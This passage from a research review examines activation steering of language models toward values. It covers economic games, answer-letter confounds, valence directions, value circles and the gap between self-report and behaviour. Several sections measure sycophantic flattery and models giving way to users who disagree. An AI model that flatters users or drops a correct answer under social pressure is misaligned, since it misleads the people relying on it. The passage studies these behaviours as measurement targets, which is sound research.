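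The choice should also stay the same when the researcher adds a random direction of the same length at the same layer and tokens. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) combines several of these controls in a test of which of two documents a Qwen model relies on. The test used 100 questions, each asked with the documents in both orders. The model answered from the document labelled 2 in 51.5% of cases without steering, 74.7% with positive steering and 32.2% with negative steering. With the random direction, the share stayed between 51.0% and 52.3%.

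Random directions are not always so harmless. Lin and colleagues measured both how far each decision moved, whichever way it went, and how far it moved in the direction that research on people predicts for that emotion. Both are fractions of the possible range, averaged over games. These are four of their models, reasoning step by step:

| Model | Movement: emotion | Movement: random | Predicted direction: emotion | Predicted direction: random |
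|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.393 | 0.401 | 0.063 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.376 | 0.384 | 0.061 | 0.008 |
| InternVL3 1B | 0.322 | 0.328 | 0.071 | 0.004 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.246 | 0.252 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

Random vectors moved decisions slightly further than emotion vectors in all 23 models, by an oddly uniform 0.005 to 0.008. Anyone who measured only the amount of movement would have concluded that emotions strongly affect these models' decisions, from an effect that random vectors also produce. Only movement in the predicted direction distinguishes emotion vectors from random ones, and that movement is small. Lin and colleagues also removed emotional wording from the options, so a model steered towards anger couldn't simply pick the angry-sounding one.

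Like Shi's moral framing direction, a direction for another feature of the wording, such as tone, is a harder test than a random one.

### Altruism and forgiveness in games

Sun and Zhang's games are among the few experiments that record wording and decisions under the same steering. The altruism vector that raised the average gift in the Dictator Game from $15 to $55 also changed the vocabulary:

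| Average uses per answer | Strength −3 | No steering | Strength +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "utility", Dictator Game | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| "kind", Dictator Game | 0 | 0.02 | 1.1 |
| "payoff", Apology Game | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.06 |

The model's wording followed the sign of the steering, but its gifts only partly did. Subtracting the vector made the model slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2. Beyond that, its offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum games rose again, even though its answers at −3 often used the word "utility". Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions. Disruption could also explain the reversal, because a model that normally gives $15 can err much further upwards than downwards. The same concern applies, less strongly, to the rise to $55. Sun and Zhang don't report steering with random directions, which would have shown how much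 a vector of this size raises gifts regardless of what it encodes.

In the Apology Game, where the model decides how much to repay a player it has cost $100, the altruism rating tripled while the offer rose by only half. The size of this gap is hard to judge, partly because it was measured at a strength of 5, outside the range of −3 to 3 on which Sun and Zhang base most of their analysis. At extreme strengths they saw grandiose language, switches between English and Chinese, and reasons that didn't match the final choice. The ratios also depend on the starting points. If a rating rose from 15 to 45 and an offer from $60 to $90, the rating would have tripled and the offer risen by half, yet each would have moved by 30 points on a 100-point scale. It would be more informative to express each increase as a share of the increase that an explicit instruction to be altruistic produces.

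The forgiveness results don't have this problem, because the ratings and the choices moved in opposite directions. GPT-4.1-mini rated the steered answers as more forgiving in every game. Yet in the Trust Game, against a player who had earlier kept everything, the steered model sent less as steering increased. Without steering, it tended to sympathize with the other player's difficulties and mention what it might gain by investing, but with steering it stressed caution.

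Someone can forgive a person and still not lend them money, so the Trust Game alone can't show whether the vector represents forgiveness. The costly punishment game is better evidence, because paying to punish someone is hard to reconcile with forgiving them. The other player has taken $15 too much from a shared pool, and the model can pay $5 to make that player lose $15. The model's choices became less forgiving in this game too. The vector evidently encodes something about how forgiving people talk, but it isn't a representation of forgiveness that guides choices.

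These results all come from one model with 7 billion parameters. The ratings are also circular, as in other persona-vector studies, because GPT-4.1-mini both selected the answers used to build each vector and scored the steered answers. GPT-4.1-mini also extracted the decisions from the text, but a dollar amount leaves little room for bias, so the gifts are the strongest part of the study.

### Features that promote the answer itself

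Zhang and colleagues used no judges, but their study shows that problems can remain without them. They compared prompts that differed in one word, "generous" or "selfish", and selected 2,048 sparse features that consistently distinguished the two across nine versions of the prompt. They then tested the features by activation patching, running the model on one prompt while replacing selected activations with those from another.

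Patching 328 features that are relatively active on reasoning problems, using their values from the selfish prompt, lowered the average gift under the generous prompt by 10.3 percentage points. The gift fell by 1.0 point with 327 features that are relatively active on tasks about sentiment, stereotypes and common misconceptions, and by 0.6 points with an equally large random sample of the remaining candidates. The average gifts under the two prompts differ by 27 points, so patching the reasoning-related features closed a little over a third of the gap. The random sample is a better control than random directions would be, because its features also distinguish the generous prompt from the selfish one.

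The researchers also sorted features by the tokens they promote. Patching features that promote words about strategy changed the gifts substantially, while patching features that promote words such as "sad" or "happy" hardly changed them. This result may not separate value from tone, as a localization claim requires, because the list of strategy words includes "0", "zero", "half", "40", "50" and "60". One of the features, in layer 28, mostly promotes "zero" and "0", and another, in layer 23, promotes "split" and "50". The model must answer with a number in this game, so a feature that promotes "50" promotes one of the possible answers. Such features may carry out a decision the model has already made elsewhere.

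With no persona in the prompt, adding the combined vector moved gifts towards an equal split, and subtracting it moved them towards zero. In the Trust Game, adding the vector raised the share invested from 16.4% to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 2.8%. A direction for generosity would produce these steering results, but so would a direction that makes "50" more likely and "0" less likely.

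As a placebo, Zhang and colleagues steered the model while it worked on three puzzles with whole-number solutions, and its answers barely changed. This shows that steering does not scramble numbers in general. But the correct answers are 1, 5 and 7, and if the model is confident in one of them, steering may not push its answer towards 50. A better placebo would ask the model to estimate an uncertain quantity on the same scale, such as the percentage of households in a fictional town that own a bicycle.

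Another of their experiments could separate the two accounts more directly. They changed the game so that the other player received only a quarter of each dollar given, or four times as much. To equalize the players' final amounts, the model would have to give $80 in the first case and $20 in the second. A direction that encodes equal outcomes should therefore pull gifts towards 80 and 20, while one that promotes "50" should pull both towards 50. Positive steering raised the gifts in both versions, but telling the two accounts apart also requires knowing the amounts at which the gifts settle.

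### Changing what the options are called

Lettered options have the same weakness, but it is easier to test for. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used NormBank, a collection of social situations in which a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected. They extracted steering directions with A always meaning taboo, B normal and C expected, then kept the direction fixed and changed which letter stood for which answer. A direction from "taboo" to "expected" should make "expected" more likely whatever its letter, but a direction that encodes the letters will keep making C more likely.

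The table shows averages over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three such directions. Each figure is the change in the log-likelihood of the target answer relative to the contrasting answer, after subtracting the effect of random directions.

| A, B and C stand for | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
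| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

When the answer letters change, most of the steering effect stays with the original letter, and in two arrangements the intended answer becomes less likely. In the original arrangement, the steering appears to work completely, and comparing it with a random direction wouldn't have exposed the problem. Gao and colleagues isolated the small part of each direction that affects the model's preference among the letters. It made up 15.4% of the direction's squared length and produced 96.3% of the shift towards the original letter.

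The problem appeared mainly in later layers. Halfway through the models, the shift towards the meaning was still larger than the shift towards the letter, but three quarters of the way through, the shift towards the letter dominated. When the researchers extracted the direction from activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen any options, the shift towards the letter fell by 98%. Extracting a value direction before the options appear is therefore safer, though it doesn't guarantee that the direction encodes the value.

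Steering sometimes follows the meaning of an option rather than its letter. It did so more often than not for Qwen2.5 7B in a fuller version of the test, which also varied the order of the rows and replaced A, B and C with other symbols. On a dataset where models rate actions as bad, okay or good, the shift towards the meaning was larger than the shift towards the letter in all five new arrangements. This is encouraging because that task is closer to most studies of values, but a researcher still has to run the test to know which one steering follows. The test should vary position, letter and meaning separately, because swapping the order of two options isn't enough if each letter keeps its position.

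Even a well-controlled multiple-choice result may not predict what a model does in ordinary conversation. Gao and colleagues tested published directions for sycophancy and refusal in Llama 2 on both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The sycophancy direction slightly lowered sycophancy in multiple-choice answers but raised it in open-ended ones. The refusal direction worked well on multiple choice but had no clear effect on open-ended answers. LLM judges scored the open-ended answers, but their scores closely matched human scores on a sample of 180.

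### A valence direction beside an output-aligned direction

A direction that directly promotes one answer is a poor candidate for a value but a good positive control, an intervention that must work if the experiment is set up correctly. Bianco and Shiller (2026) used one in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, a study of pain and pleasure in Gemma 2 9B. The prompts told the model to maximize its points by choosing 1, 2 or 3, each worth that many points. Some prompts added that choosing 3 would bring a moment of pain, and others that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. The prompts otherwise differed only in the intensity, given either as a number from 1 to 10 or in words such as "mild" and "intense".

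Varying only a quantity in this way is a good test of whether a model weighs what an option is worth, because the vocabulary stays the same while the stakes change. The model's behaviour before any steering was not what a careful weighing would produce:

| Condition | Chose 2 | Chose 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No pain or pleasure | 0% | 100% |
| Pain for choosing 3, as a number | 99.2% | 0% |
| Pain for choosing 3, in words | 98.5% | 0.5% |
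| Pleasure for choosing 2, as a number | 97.8% | 0.8% |
| Pleasure for choosing 2, in words | 0.25% | 99.25% |

The model avoided pain rated 1 out of 10 as reliably as pain rated 10, so its choices responded to the mention of pain, not the amount. Pleasure changed its choices when the prompt gave a number, but almost never when the prompt used words.

Bianco and Shiller extracted a valence direction by subtracting the average activation on pain prompts from the average on pleasure prompts. The prompts always contain one word or the other, so it isn't surprising that probes told them apart perfectly from the first layers. (The word-count baseline scored an AUC of only 0.26, or 0.74 with the labels flipped. Since the two words alone separate the prompts, something probably went wrong in fitting it.)

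The positive control was the difference between the unembedding columns for "2" and "3", which directly raises the score of one digit relative to the other. Bianco and Shiller added each direction to the stream at layer 15 and measured the margin, which is the logit for "2" minus the logit for "3". The percentages are the chance of choosing 2 over 3, calculated from the average margin.

| Direction | Strength −200 | No steering | Strength +200 |
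|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | −0.31 (42%) | 1.25 (78%) | 2.19 (90%) |
| Output-aligned | −57.9 (0%) | 1.25 (78%) | 51.1 (100%) |

Steering along the output-aligned direction moved the choice about 40 to 50 times as far as steering along the valence direction did. This shows that the code intervenes in the right place and measures the right number, so the valence direction's weak effect isn't a technical failure. It also shows that a large effect isn't evidence that a direction represents a value, because the output-aligned direction has nothing to do with pain or pleasure. A researcher who ranks candidate directions by how strongly they move the answer will tend to select output-aligned ones.

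The experiment has no random-direction control, and a rough calculation suggests that one would have mattered. Gemma 2 9B's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{3584} \approx 0.017$ with any given direction. If effects add up linearly, that overlap with the output-aligned direction would shift the margin by 0.8 to 1.0 at a strength of 200. The valence direction shifted it by 0.94 and 1.56. The effect had the sign Bianco and Shiller expected at five of the six layers they tried and the opposite sign at layer 13, but neighbouring layers are not independent tests. At layer 10, positive steering raised the margin by 0.13 and negative steering lowered it by 1.50. That gives a part that reverses with the sign of the steering, 0.81, and a part common to both signs, −0.69, so almost half of the larger shift did not depend on the sign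 of the steering.

The expected sign of the effect is also unclear. Choosing 2 brings pleasure in one set of prompts and avoids pain in the other. A more pleasant internal state might make the model choose 2 more often in the pleasure prompts and, by making the pain seem milder, less often in the pain prompts. Averaging over both sets could hide these opposite effects. Attaching the pain to 2 in half of the prompts would give a clear prediction, and so would steering the tokens of only one option, as Gilg and colleagues did with pairs of tasks.

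Removing the valence component at layer 15 lowered the margin by 0.125. Bianco and Shiller describe the effect as modest and consistent with a computation spread over many components. They studied only the first 16 of Gemma's 42 layers, so a stronger effect may exist in later layers.

### Steering an experience and measuring a later choice

Steering the model at one point in the text and asking for the decision later also avoids pushing on the answer directly. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* adapts a method from animal research, in which an animal comes to prefer a place where it was in a pleasant state. The model reads about visits to different zones, and the experimenters add the valence direction during the visits to one of them. They then ask the model which zone it would choose. The prompt doesn't need to call either zone pleasant, so emotional wording can't explain a preference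 for the steered zone. A direct push on the answer token is also an unlikely explanation, because the steering is applied during the visits.

The model's choices shifted with the sign of the steering, which is better evidence of an evaluation than a change of tone would be. In some versions, though, the visits belonged to a character named Maya, and steering her visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering its own visits did. This suggests that the steering marks the zone as good for anyone, as a general good-bad signal would. Some distinction appeared when the experimenters asked about the choices separately. The model's own choice moved somewhat more when they steered its own visits, and its prediction of Maya's choice moved more when they steered hers. A study of benevolence could use the same design by steering a passage about who benefits from an option and then asking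 for a choice that contains no kind words.

### Less flattery without more honest challenge

Some values don't naturally show up as an amount or a chosen option that can be recorded. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) studied whether models challenge people who ask for personal advice and need to be challenged, in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*. An LLM judge decided from each situation whether pushback was warranted, then checked whether the reply made a challenge its central point without showing contempt.

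OLMo-3 7B pushed back in about 16% of the situations that warranted it. Subtracting a persona vector for sycophancy, which should make the model less eager to please, raised this to only 18% at one strength and 20% at double that strength. So the vector captures part of what makes an answer flattering, but subtracting it did little to make the model choose to challenge someone. Larger strengths might have done more.

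A direction built specifically from replies with constructive pushback had a larger effect:

| Steering | Pushback where warranted | Pushback where unwarranted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 1% |
| Pushback direction, strength 1 | 23% | 3% |
| Pushback direction, strength 2 | 28% | 2% |
| Pushback direction, strength 3 | 39% | 5% |

The right-hand column matters because a direction that made the model generally argumentative would also raise the middle column. At strength 3, the odds of pushback rose about threefold where it was warranted and about fivefold where it wasn't, although rounding makes the second figure imprecise. This fits a direction that lowers the model's threshold for challenging anyone. If the direction made the model better at recognizing who needs a challenge, the odds should have risen mainly in the warranted cases.

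Kumar and colleagues call these results exploratory. They had also used some of the test situations to build the direction, and on the half they hadn't used, strength 3 gave about 38% and 7%. They built the direction partly from the replies of models they had trained to give better advice, so the results don't show that the original model contained such a direction. They used random directions only in a different experiment and did not match them for size.

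An LLM judge also decided every outcome in the table. This calls for caution, because in the same study LLM judges reported less potential harm in one fine-tuned model's replies than in the original model's, while 159 people with experience of giving advice perceived more. Part of the experiment wouldn't need a judge, because some of the situations come from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and a model can answer that question with a one-word verdict. Comparing these verdicts with the full replies under the same steering would show whether steering had changed the model's judgment or only how readily the model expresses it.

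## Testing whether the effect carries over to other tasks and related values

A direction that changes a model's choices may work only in the task it came from. If a direction that increases giving in the Dictator Game encodes benevolence, it should also make the model more likely to recommend driving a neighbour to hospital. This should hold in both French and English, and whether the model answers with a number, a letter or a paragraph. The direction should also increase concern for strangers and reduce the pursuit of power. If it instead encodes a word or a tone, its effect should weaken as tasks become less similar to the original texts, and it should affect other values only to the extent that they share the same vocabulary.

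Transfer tests vary in how much they change. This is a rough order, from easiest to hardest:

| Test | What is new | What can still pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions | The sentences | Topic, answer format, common value words |
| New topics | The subject matter | Tone, answer format, common value words |
| New answer format, language or persona | The way of answering | Translated value words, obedience to the prompt |
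| Events that show the value without naming it | Almost all of the vocabulary | Recognition of the value, with no effect on choices |
| Choices in described situations | A decision between options | Knowledge of which option the value calls for |
| Actions with consequences, over several steps | Tools, competing goals and pressure | A general good-bad signal or a change of character |

Han and colleagues found that their directions carried over to translated questionnaires and to a text adventure, the latter being close to the hardest test. Gilg and colleagues' preference probe carried over between prompted personas. A failure on the harder tests is difficult to interpret, because instructions and other goals also affect what a model does in a long task. A success is the strongest evidence when the researcher fixes the direction, layer and strength beforehand, since choosing a new strength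 for each task gives the researcher another chance to find one that works.

### From descriptions of a value to events and decisions

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on abstract descriptions of ten values, such as equality, integrity, curiosity and rest, and then applied the probes to concrete events and decisions. For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated ones, and a language model explained each sentence in up to 80 words. GPT-4o then scored every word of the explanations from 0 to 6 for how strongly it brought the value to mind, and a linear probe learned to predict the scores.

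In all six models (3 to 9 billion parameters), the probes scored higher on texts about their own value than on texts about the other nine. This held for new descriptions, stories, and the models' comments on dilemmas. A typical story for curiosity describes children spending hours deciphering a diary they found in an attic, without using the word "curiosity".

Vocabulary may contribute more than that example suggests. GPT-4o had to use the value's name in every relevant sentence and avoid it in the others. For the comments on dilemmas, the model was prompted to analyse the text "only from the perspective of human-value", which encourages it to name values. Some stories also name the value, including one about a scientist who persists out of ego and "not by courage". The study has no text-only baseline, so it's unclear how much of the transfer depends on more than these words.

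Zhang, Kang and colleagues then steered the models along the probe directions. Steering changed whether a model judged a story to be related to the value and which of two actions it chose in a dilemma, but not its judgments about the abstract descriptions. The researchers suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors, but the choice of test items could also explain the difference. They discarded stories and dilemmas on which the unsteered model was already nearly certain, but kept the abstract descriptions, most of which the model judged clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant. A probability already close to 0 or 1 is hard to shift by steering. They also used different steering strengths for different models, values and tasks.

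The model's choices in the dilemmas may partly reflect the letters of the options. The prompt that generated the dilemmas asked for option A to be the action that fits the value. In all ten of the paper's printed examples from Llama 3 8B, the model answers A when steered towards the value and B when steered away from it. In one example, option A is to accept a free dessert and option B is to decline it because you are already full. When steered towards satiety, the model answers "A" but then gives the text of option B, and when steered away, it answers "B" but argues for accepting the dessert. Scoring these answers by letter would record the wrong decision both times.

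The study extracted its directions from texts without lettered options. This counts in its favour, because in Gao and colleagues' experiments this kind of extraction removed nearly all of the shift towards a letter. Repeating the dilemmas with the options swapped would show whether it also did so in this study.

### Twenty values on a circle

With Schwartz's circle, researchers can test many values at once. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether steering directions for 20 values have the similarities the circle predicts. Its list splits several of the ten basic values into parts, such as Power over people and Power over resources, and adds a few new ones.

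The dataset has 26,428 examples, each with a question, an answer that expresses a value and an answer that doesn't. Almost all come from an existing collection of arguments on public issues, in which crowdworkers had marked the values that each argument expresses. The argument's conclusion became the question, and a supporting premise became the answer that expresses the value. A language model wrote the other answer, for example by objecting to the cost of a policy. The main experiments used 200 examples per value.

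Neighbours on the circle are 18 degrees apart, so the predicted similarity between values $b$ and $c$ is

$$T_{bc} = \cos\left(18^\circ \times \min(|b-c|,\; 20-|b-c|)\right)$$

where $b$ and $c$ are positions from 1 to 20. Caring for people close to you (a part of Benevolence) is next to concern for equality and justice (a part of Universalism), so the prediction for that pair is 0.95. For values a quarter of the way round it is 0, and for caring and power over people, which are exactly opposite, it is −1.

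To measure the actual similarities, the researchers subtracted the average of all 20 directions from each one and computed the cosine for each of the 190 pairs. They then calculated the rank correlation between these cosines and the predicted similarities. They compared seven steering methods. Four start from differences between the model's activations on the two kinds of answer, and the other three train a direction to make the model produce the desired answer.

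| Method | Circle: Qwen3.5 9B, base | Circle: Qwen3.5 9B, instruction-tuned | Accuracy gain: Qwen base | Circle: Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy gain: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in sparse features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| Rotation towards the difference in means | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| Path set by a classifier | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
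| Raw activations, no steering | 0.22 | 0.13 | – | 0.24 | – |
| Trained on preferences | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| Trained on answers | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| One training step | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |

Accuracy here is how often the model, given two answers, picks the one that expresses the value. Gains are in percentage points. Accuracy measures recognition or endorsement of an answer and doesn't require the model to act.

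On Qwen, the trained directions raise accuracy almost as much as those computed from differences in activations, but they show no significant match with the circle. A direction can therefore work well on its target without reflecting how the model organizes values. Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that the trained directions rely on shortcuts, while differences in activations capture meaningful structure. On Llama, however, three of the four difference methods raise accuracy more than twice as much as any trained direction.

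The match was weaker after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers take this as a sign that the training erodes the value structure, but it may instead move that structure to other layers or make it less linear. The strongest results therefore come from models without instruction tuning, which few people use as chatbots.

Within a model family, larger models matched the circle better. In Qwen3.5, for example, the correlation for difference in means rose from 0.25 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.46 at 9 billion. Small differences between models deserve little weight, however, because the paper reports 0.37 for difference in means on Llama 3.1 8B in one comparison and 0.50 in another.

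#### Paraphrases and overlapping labels

People wrote most of the answers that express a value, and a language model wrote the others, so each direction could partly encode who wrote the text. Subtracting the average of all 20 directions removes most of this authorship signal from the circle test, because the difference in authorship is similar for every value. The subtraction doesn't remove the signal from the accuracy gains.

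The paraphrase check addresses authorship more directly. A language model rewrote the questions and both answers, and the researchers extracted all the directions again. On Qwen, the correlation for difference in means stayed at 0.46 and the one for sparse features fell only to 0.44. A fresh set of examples gave 0.44 and 0.45. The structure therefore doesn't depend on particular sentences or on one side's writing style. But paraphrasing doesn't change an argument's topic, such as pollution, so the check can't separate the value from its usual topics.

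Overlapping labels are harder to rule out. The 25,517 examples from the argument collection come from at most 9,324 arguments, so each argument has at least 2.7 values on average. If arguments that express caring often express concern for equality too, the average for each value will contain a good deal of the other, and the two directions will be similar regardless of how the model treats the two values. When the researchers gave priority to arguments with a single label, the correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.32 for difference in means and from 0.51 to 0.31 for sparse features. Even then, only about half of the examples had a single label.

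Abootorabi and colleagues note that the correlation for raw activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, and attribute the drop partly to the different mix of examples. Overlapping labels would also lower the raw correlation, because the raw averages use the same texts.

The tests also overstate significance because they treat the 190 pairs as independent, although all of them come from 20 directions. A better test would shuffle the order of the values many times and count how often a shuffled circle fits as well as the real one. The highest correlations would probably remain significant, but those near 0.2 might not.

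Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, trained a classifier to detect 19 of Schwartz's values in sentences. Penalizing guesses that were far from the right value on Schwartz's circle helped only slightly, and no more than a control that applied the same penalty with the values in random order. A second control based the distances on how often two labels occur together. In a steering study, that control would show how much of the circular pattern comes from overlapping labels.

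#### Whether text alone has the same structure

As with the shared axes that Han and colleagues found, the circle could come from the way people write about values. There is good evidence that text embeddings have a similar structure. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) embedded the 57 statements of a questionnaire on Schwartz's values, such as "It is important to him/her to have a good time." The similarities between the embeddings were nearly all positive at first, because the statements share much ordinary language. The researchers subtracted the average embedding from each one, much as Abootorabi and colleagues do with directions. After this, the similarities between values explained 55% of the variance in the similarities found in human answers (a correlation of about 0.74).

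That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.51, because psychologists wrote each statement to express one value, and Pellert and colleagues compared their results with human data rather than with an ideal circle. But it shows that a circular structure can come from the meaning of the texts.

This also gives another explanation for the gap between the two kinds of steering method. A difference in means is an average over texts, so it reflects whatever structure the texts have, while a direction trained to produce an answer would not be expected to. The gap would therefore appear even if the circle came entirely from the arguments.

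Abootorabi and colleagues don't report a text-only baseline. The raw activations can't replace one, because they come from the same model and include the question, whose effect largely cancels when a difference is taken. A researcher could easily add this baseline by embedding the same pairs of answers with a separate text encoder, taking the difference in means for each value, and computing the same correlation. If the encoder also reached a correlation of about 0.5, the circle would not be evidence about the model's own values.

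A more demanding test would use values that conflict but share a vocabulary. Arguments about taxing wealth can appeal to either equality or control over resources, which are exactly opposite on this circle. If the directions for these two values were still opposite when all the arguments were about tax, shared words couldn't explain the result.

### Steering towards one value and testing the others

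The circle also predicts the effects of steering. Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each value and measured the change in accuracy on the other 19, for 380 combinations. They didn't use the raw changes, because some directions are strong and raise accuracy on every value, and the answers for some values are easy to shift.

An invented example with four values shows the problem. The figures are gains in accuracy, in percentage points:

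| Steered towards | Tested on Universalism | Tested on Achievement | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | +12 | +6 | 9 |
| Power | +2 | +4 | 3 |
| Column mean | 7 | 5 | 6 |

Achievement is close to Power on the circle and opposed to Benevolence, yet steering towards Benevolence raises it more. That is because the Benevolence direction is stronger overall. To remove such differences, the researcher subtracts the row mean and the column mean from each entry and adds back the overall mean:

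$$r_{bc} = T_{bc} - \bar T_{b\cdot} - \bar T_{\cdot c} + \bar T$$

(In this formula, $T_{bc}$ is the gain on value $c$ from steering towards value $b$.) For Benevolence and Universalism, this gives $12 - 9 - 7 + 6 = 2$. The full result is:

| Steered towards | Tested on Universalism | Tested on Achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | +2 | −2 |
| Power | −2 | +2 |

The adjusted figures follow the pattern that the circle predicts. Steering towards Benevolence still raised Achievement by 6 points, but the adjusted figure is −2 because that rise was smaller than the two means would predict. The subtraction also removes what a general good-bad signal, or a tendency to agree, would add to every value. Abootorabi and colleagues write that steering "suppresses" opposing values, but all three of their transfer measures use the adjusted figures. The raw matrix is needed to tell whether opposing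 values actually fell.

One measure groups the combinations by the number of steps between the two values and tests whether the average adjusted gain falls as that number grows. A perfect decline would score 1. On Qwen, the four methods based on activation differences scored 0.33 to 0.83, and the three trained methods scored 0.08 to 0.20. On Llama, the activation-difference methods scored 0.43 to 0.99, and the trained methods scored below zero.

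One would expect this pattern from value representations. However, each entry in the matrix is based on only about 20 test questions, so one changed answer moves it by five points, and only averages over many entries mean much. The test questions also come from the same arguments, each of which has several labels, so steering towards caring may raise the score for equality because many of the answers labelled "equality" also express caring, in similar words.

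The researchers found that a better match with the circle correlated with better transfer across the 14 combinations of method and model (0.84), but accuracy on the target value predicted transfer nearly as well (0.78). The 14 points also fall into two clusters, which is too little data to say that the geometry explains the transfer.

### Causal graphs of values

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, started from the models' answers instead of a theory. They asked Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B yes-or-no questions about 17 values, such as "Should I hang around doing nothing?" for Achievement. The models answered in 100 invented roles, each with a name, a job and a personality type, and once with no role. The researchers also steered, one at a time, 25 sparse features that were highly active on the words "your values".

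An algorithm then looked for values that remained correlated when others were held fixed, and drew arrows between them. The result is a causal graph, which predicts that a change in one value will change the values downstream of it. For comparison, GPT-4o drew a graph based on Schwartz's theory. The table shows how often a value changed after another one did, for new roles and new questions:

| Model and intervention | Model's graph: predicted to change | Model's graph: not predicted | GPT-4o's graph: predicted to change | GPT-4o's graph: not predicted |
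|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, roles | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Gemma, features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Llama, roles | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama, features | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The graphs from the models' own answers predicted side effects modestly well. GPT-4o's graph did worse than no graph, since the values it linked changed less often than those it left unlinked. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' value structures differ from human ones.

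This seems to conflict with the circle in *Steering Geometry*, but the two studies measure different things. This study counts a change in either direction, whereas the circle predicts that opposed values will change in opposite directions. Several of the 17 values, such as Anxiety Disorder and Social Cynicism, aren't on Schwartz's circle, so GPT-4o decided where they belonged. A graph that predicts whether a value will change helps anticipate side effects, but it can't confirm that benevolence and power are opposed.

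The arrows may not be causal either. The usual form of this algorithm assumes that no hidden factor influences several values at once, and a role is such a factor. Assigning a role changed an average of 14.6 of the 17 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama. Steering a feature was more selective, but it still changed an average of 4.3 values in Gemma and 4.2 in Llama. Even within a single value, about one in five of the changed answers moved in the opposite direction from the rest.

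### Questionnaire answers and conduct

Kang and colleagues measured only the models' statements about what one should do. Many value-steering studies do the same, so it matters how well such statements predict how models act.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-tuned models two standard questionnaires on personality and self-control, then tested their behaviour. In a card game, the models decided how many cards to turn over at the risk of a penalty. Other tasks measured stereotyped associations, how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy, whether its confidence stayed the same on review, and whether it changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed. Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% were in the direction predicted by research on people, compared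 with the 50% expected by chance.

The researchers then told the models to be agreeable, and used a statistical model to predict from the scores whether a model had been given this persona. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that it had by about 52. The same increase in giving way to the user multiplied them by 1.03, which was not significant. One of the three wordings of the persona did detectably change the models' behavior, but much less than it changed their self-reports.

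A value direction extracted with persona prompts could easily have the same weakness, raising questionnaire scores without changing the model's behavior. But the study tested personality rather than values, and it based its expectations on humans. An agreeable model may express its agreeableness in some way other than changing its answers to dilemmas. The largest Qwen model was also an exception, with 82% of its associations in the expected direction.

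*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared questionnaire scores on Schwartz's ten values with the values reflected in respondents' choices. The researchers turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 questions, each offering four actions that reflected different values. Ten models answered these questions and the Portrait Values Questionnaire. So did 47 people, who each saw a sample of the 15,000 questions. The correlation between a respondent's questionnaire score for a value and how often they chose actions reflecting that value was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

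A correlation over only ten values is very imprecise. The 95% interval around 0.32 runs from about −0.39 to 0.79, and averaging over ten models hardly narrows it, because the models made almost identical choices. Their choices also correlated at 0.99 with the average human choices. This suggests that the results depend heavily on how sensible the action written for each value sounds. If the actions for Power tend to be bad advice, nobody will choose them, whatever they answer on a questionnaire.

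In the same study, Huang and colleagues told four of the models to pick the action that best fits a given value, and the models chose correctly 88.7% of the time. Accuracy was slightly lower when the models had to answer as a person who holds the value, with the largest average drop, 3.9%, in Gemini. A model can therefore do well at choosing value-aligned answers just by representing what the value means. Directions that raise accuracy on such a task, as in *Steering Geometry*, may only make the model focus on the value.

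Even when self-reports predict a model's conduct, they may not reveal anything specific to that model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) argues that such studies need a baseline that predicts a model's behaviour without consulting it, using other models' behaviour or a generic description of an AI assistant. It found that models describe how AI assistants in general behave, and that frontier models were no better than smaller ones at identifying their own tendencies. The share of variation specific to each model ranged from about 0.04 on tests of capability to about 0.97 on tests of how agents apply policies, so a generic answer is least useful for agents.

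People show a similar gap between what they say they would do and what they actually do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) reviews psychological studies in which answers to hypothetical dilemmas matched real behaviour less closely when the dilemma gave less context. This is a reason to use detailed situations rather than one-line questions in a transfer test.

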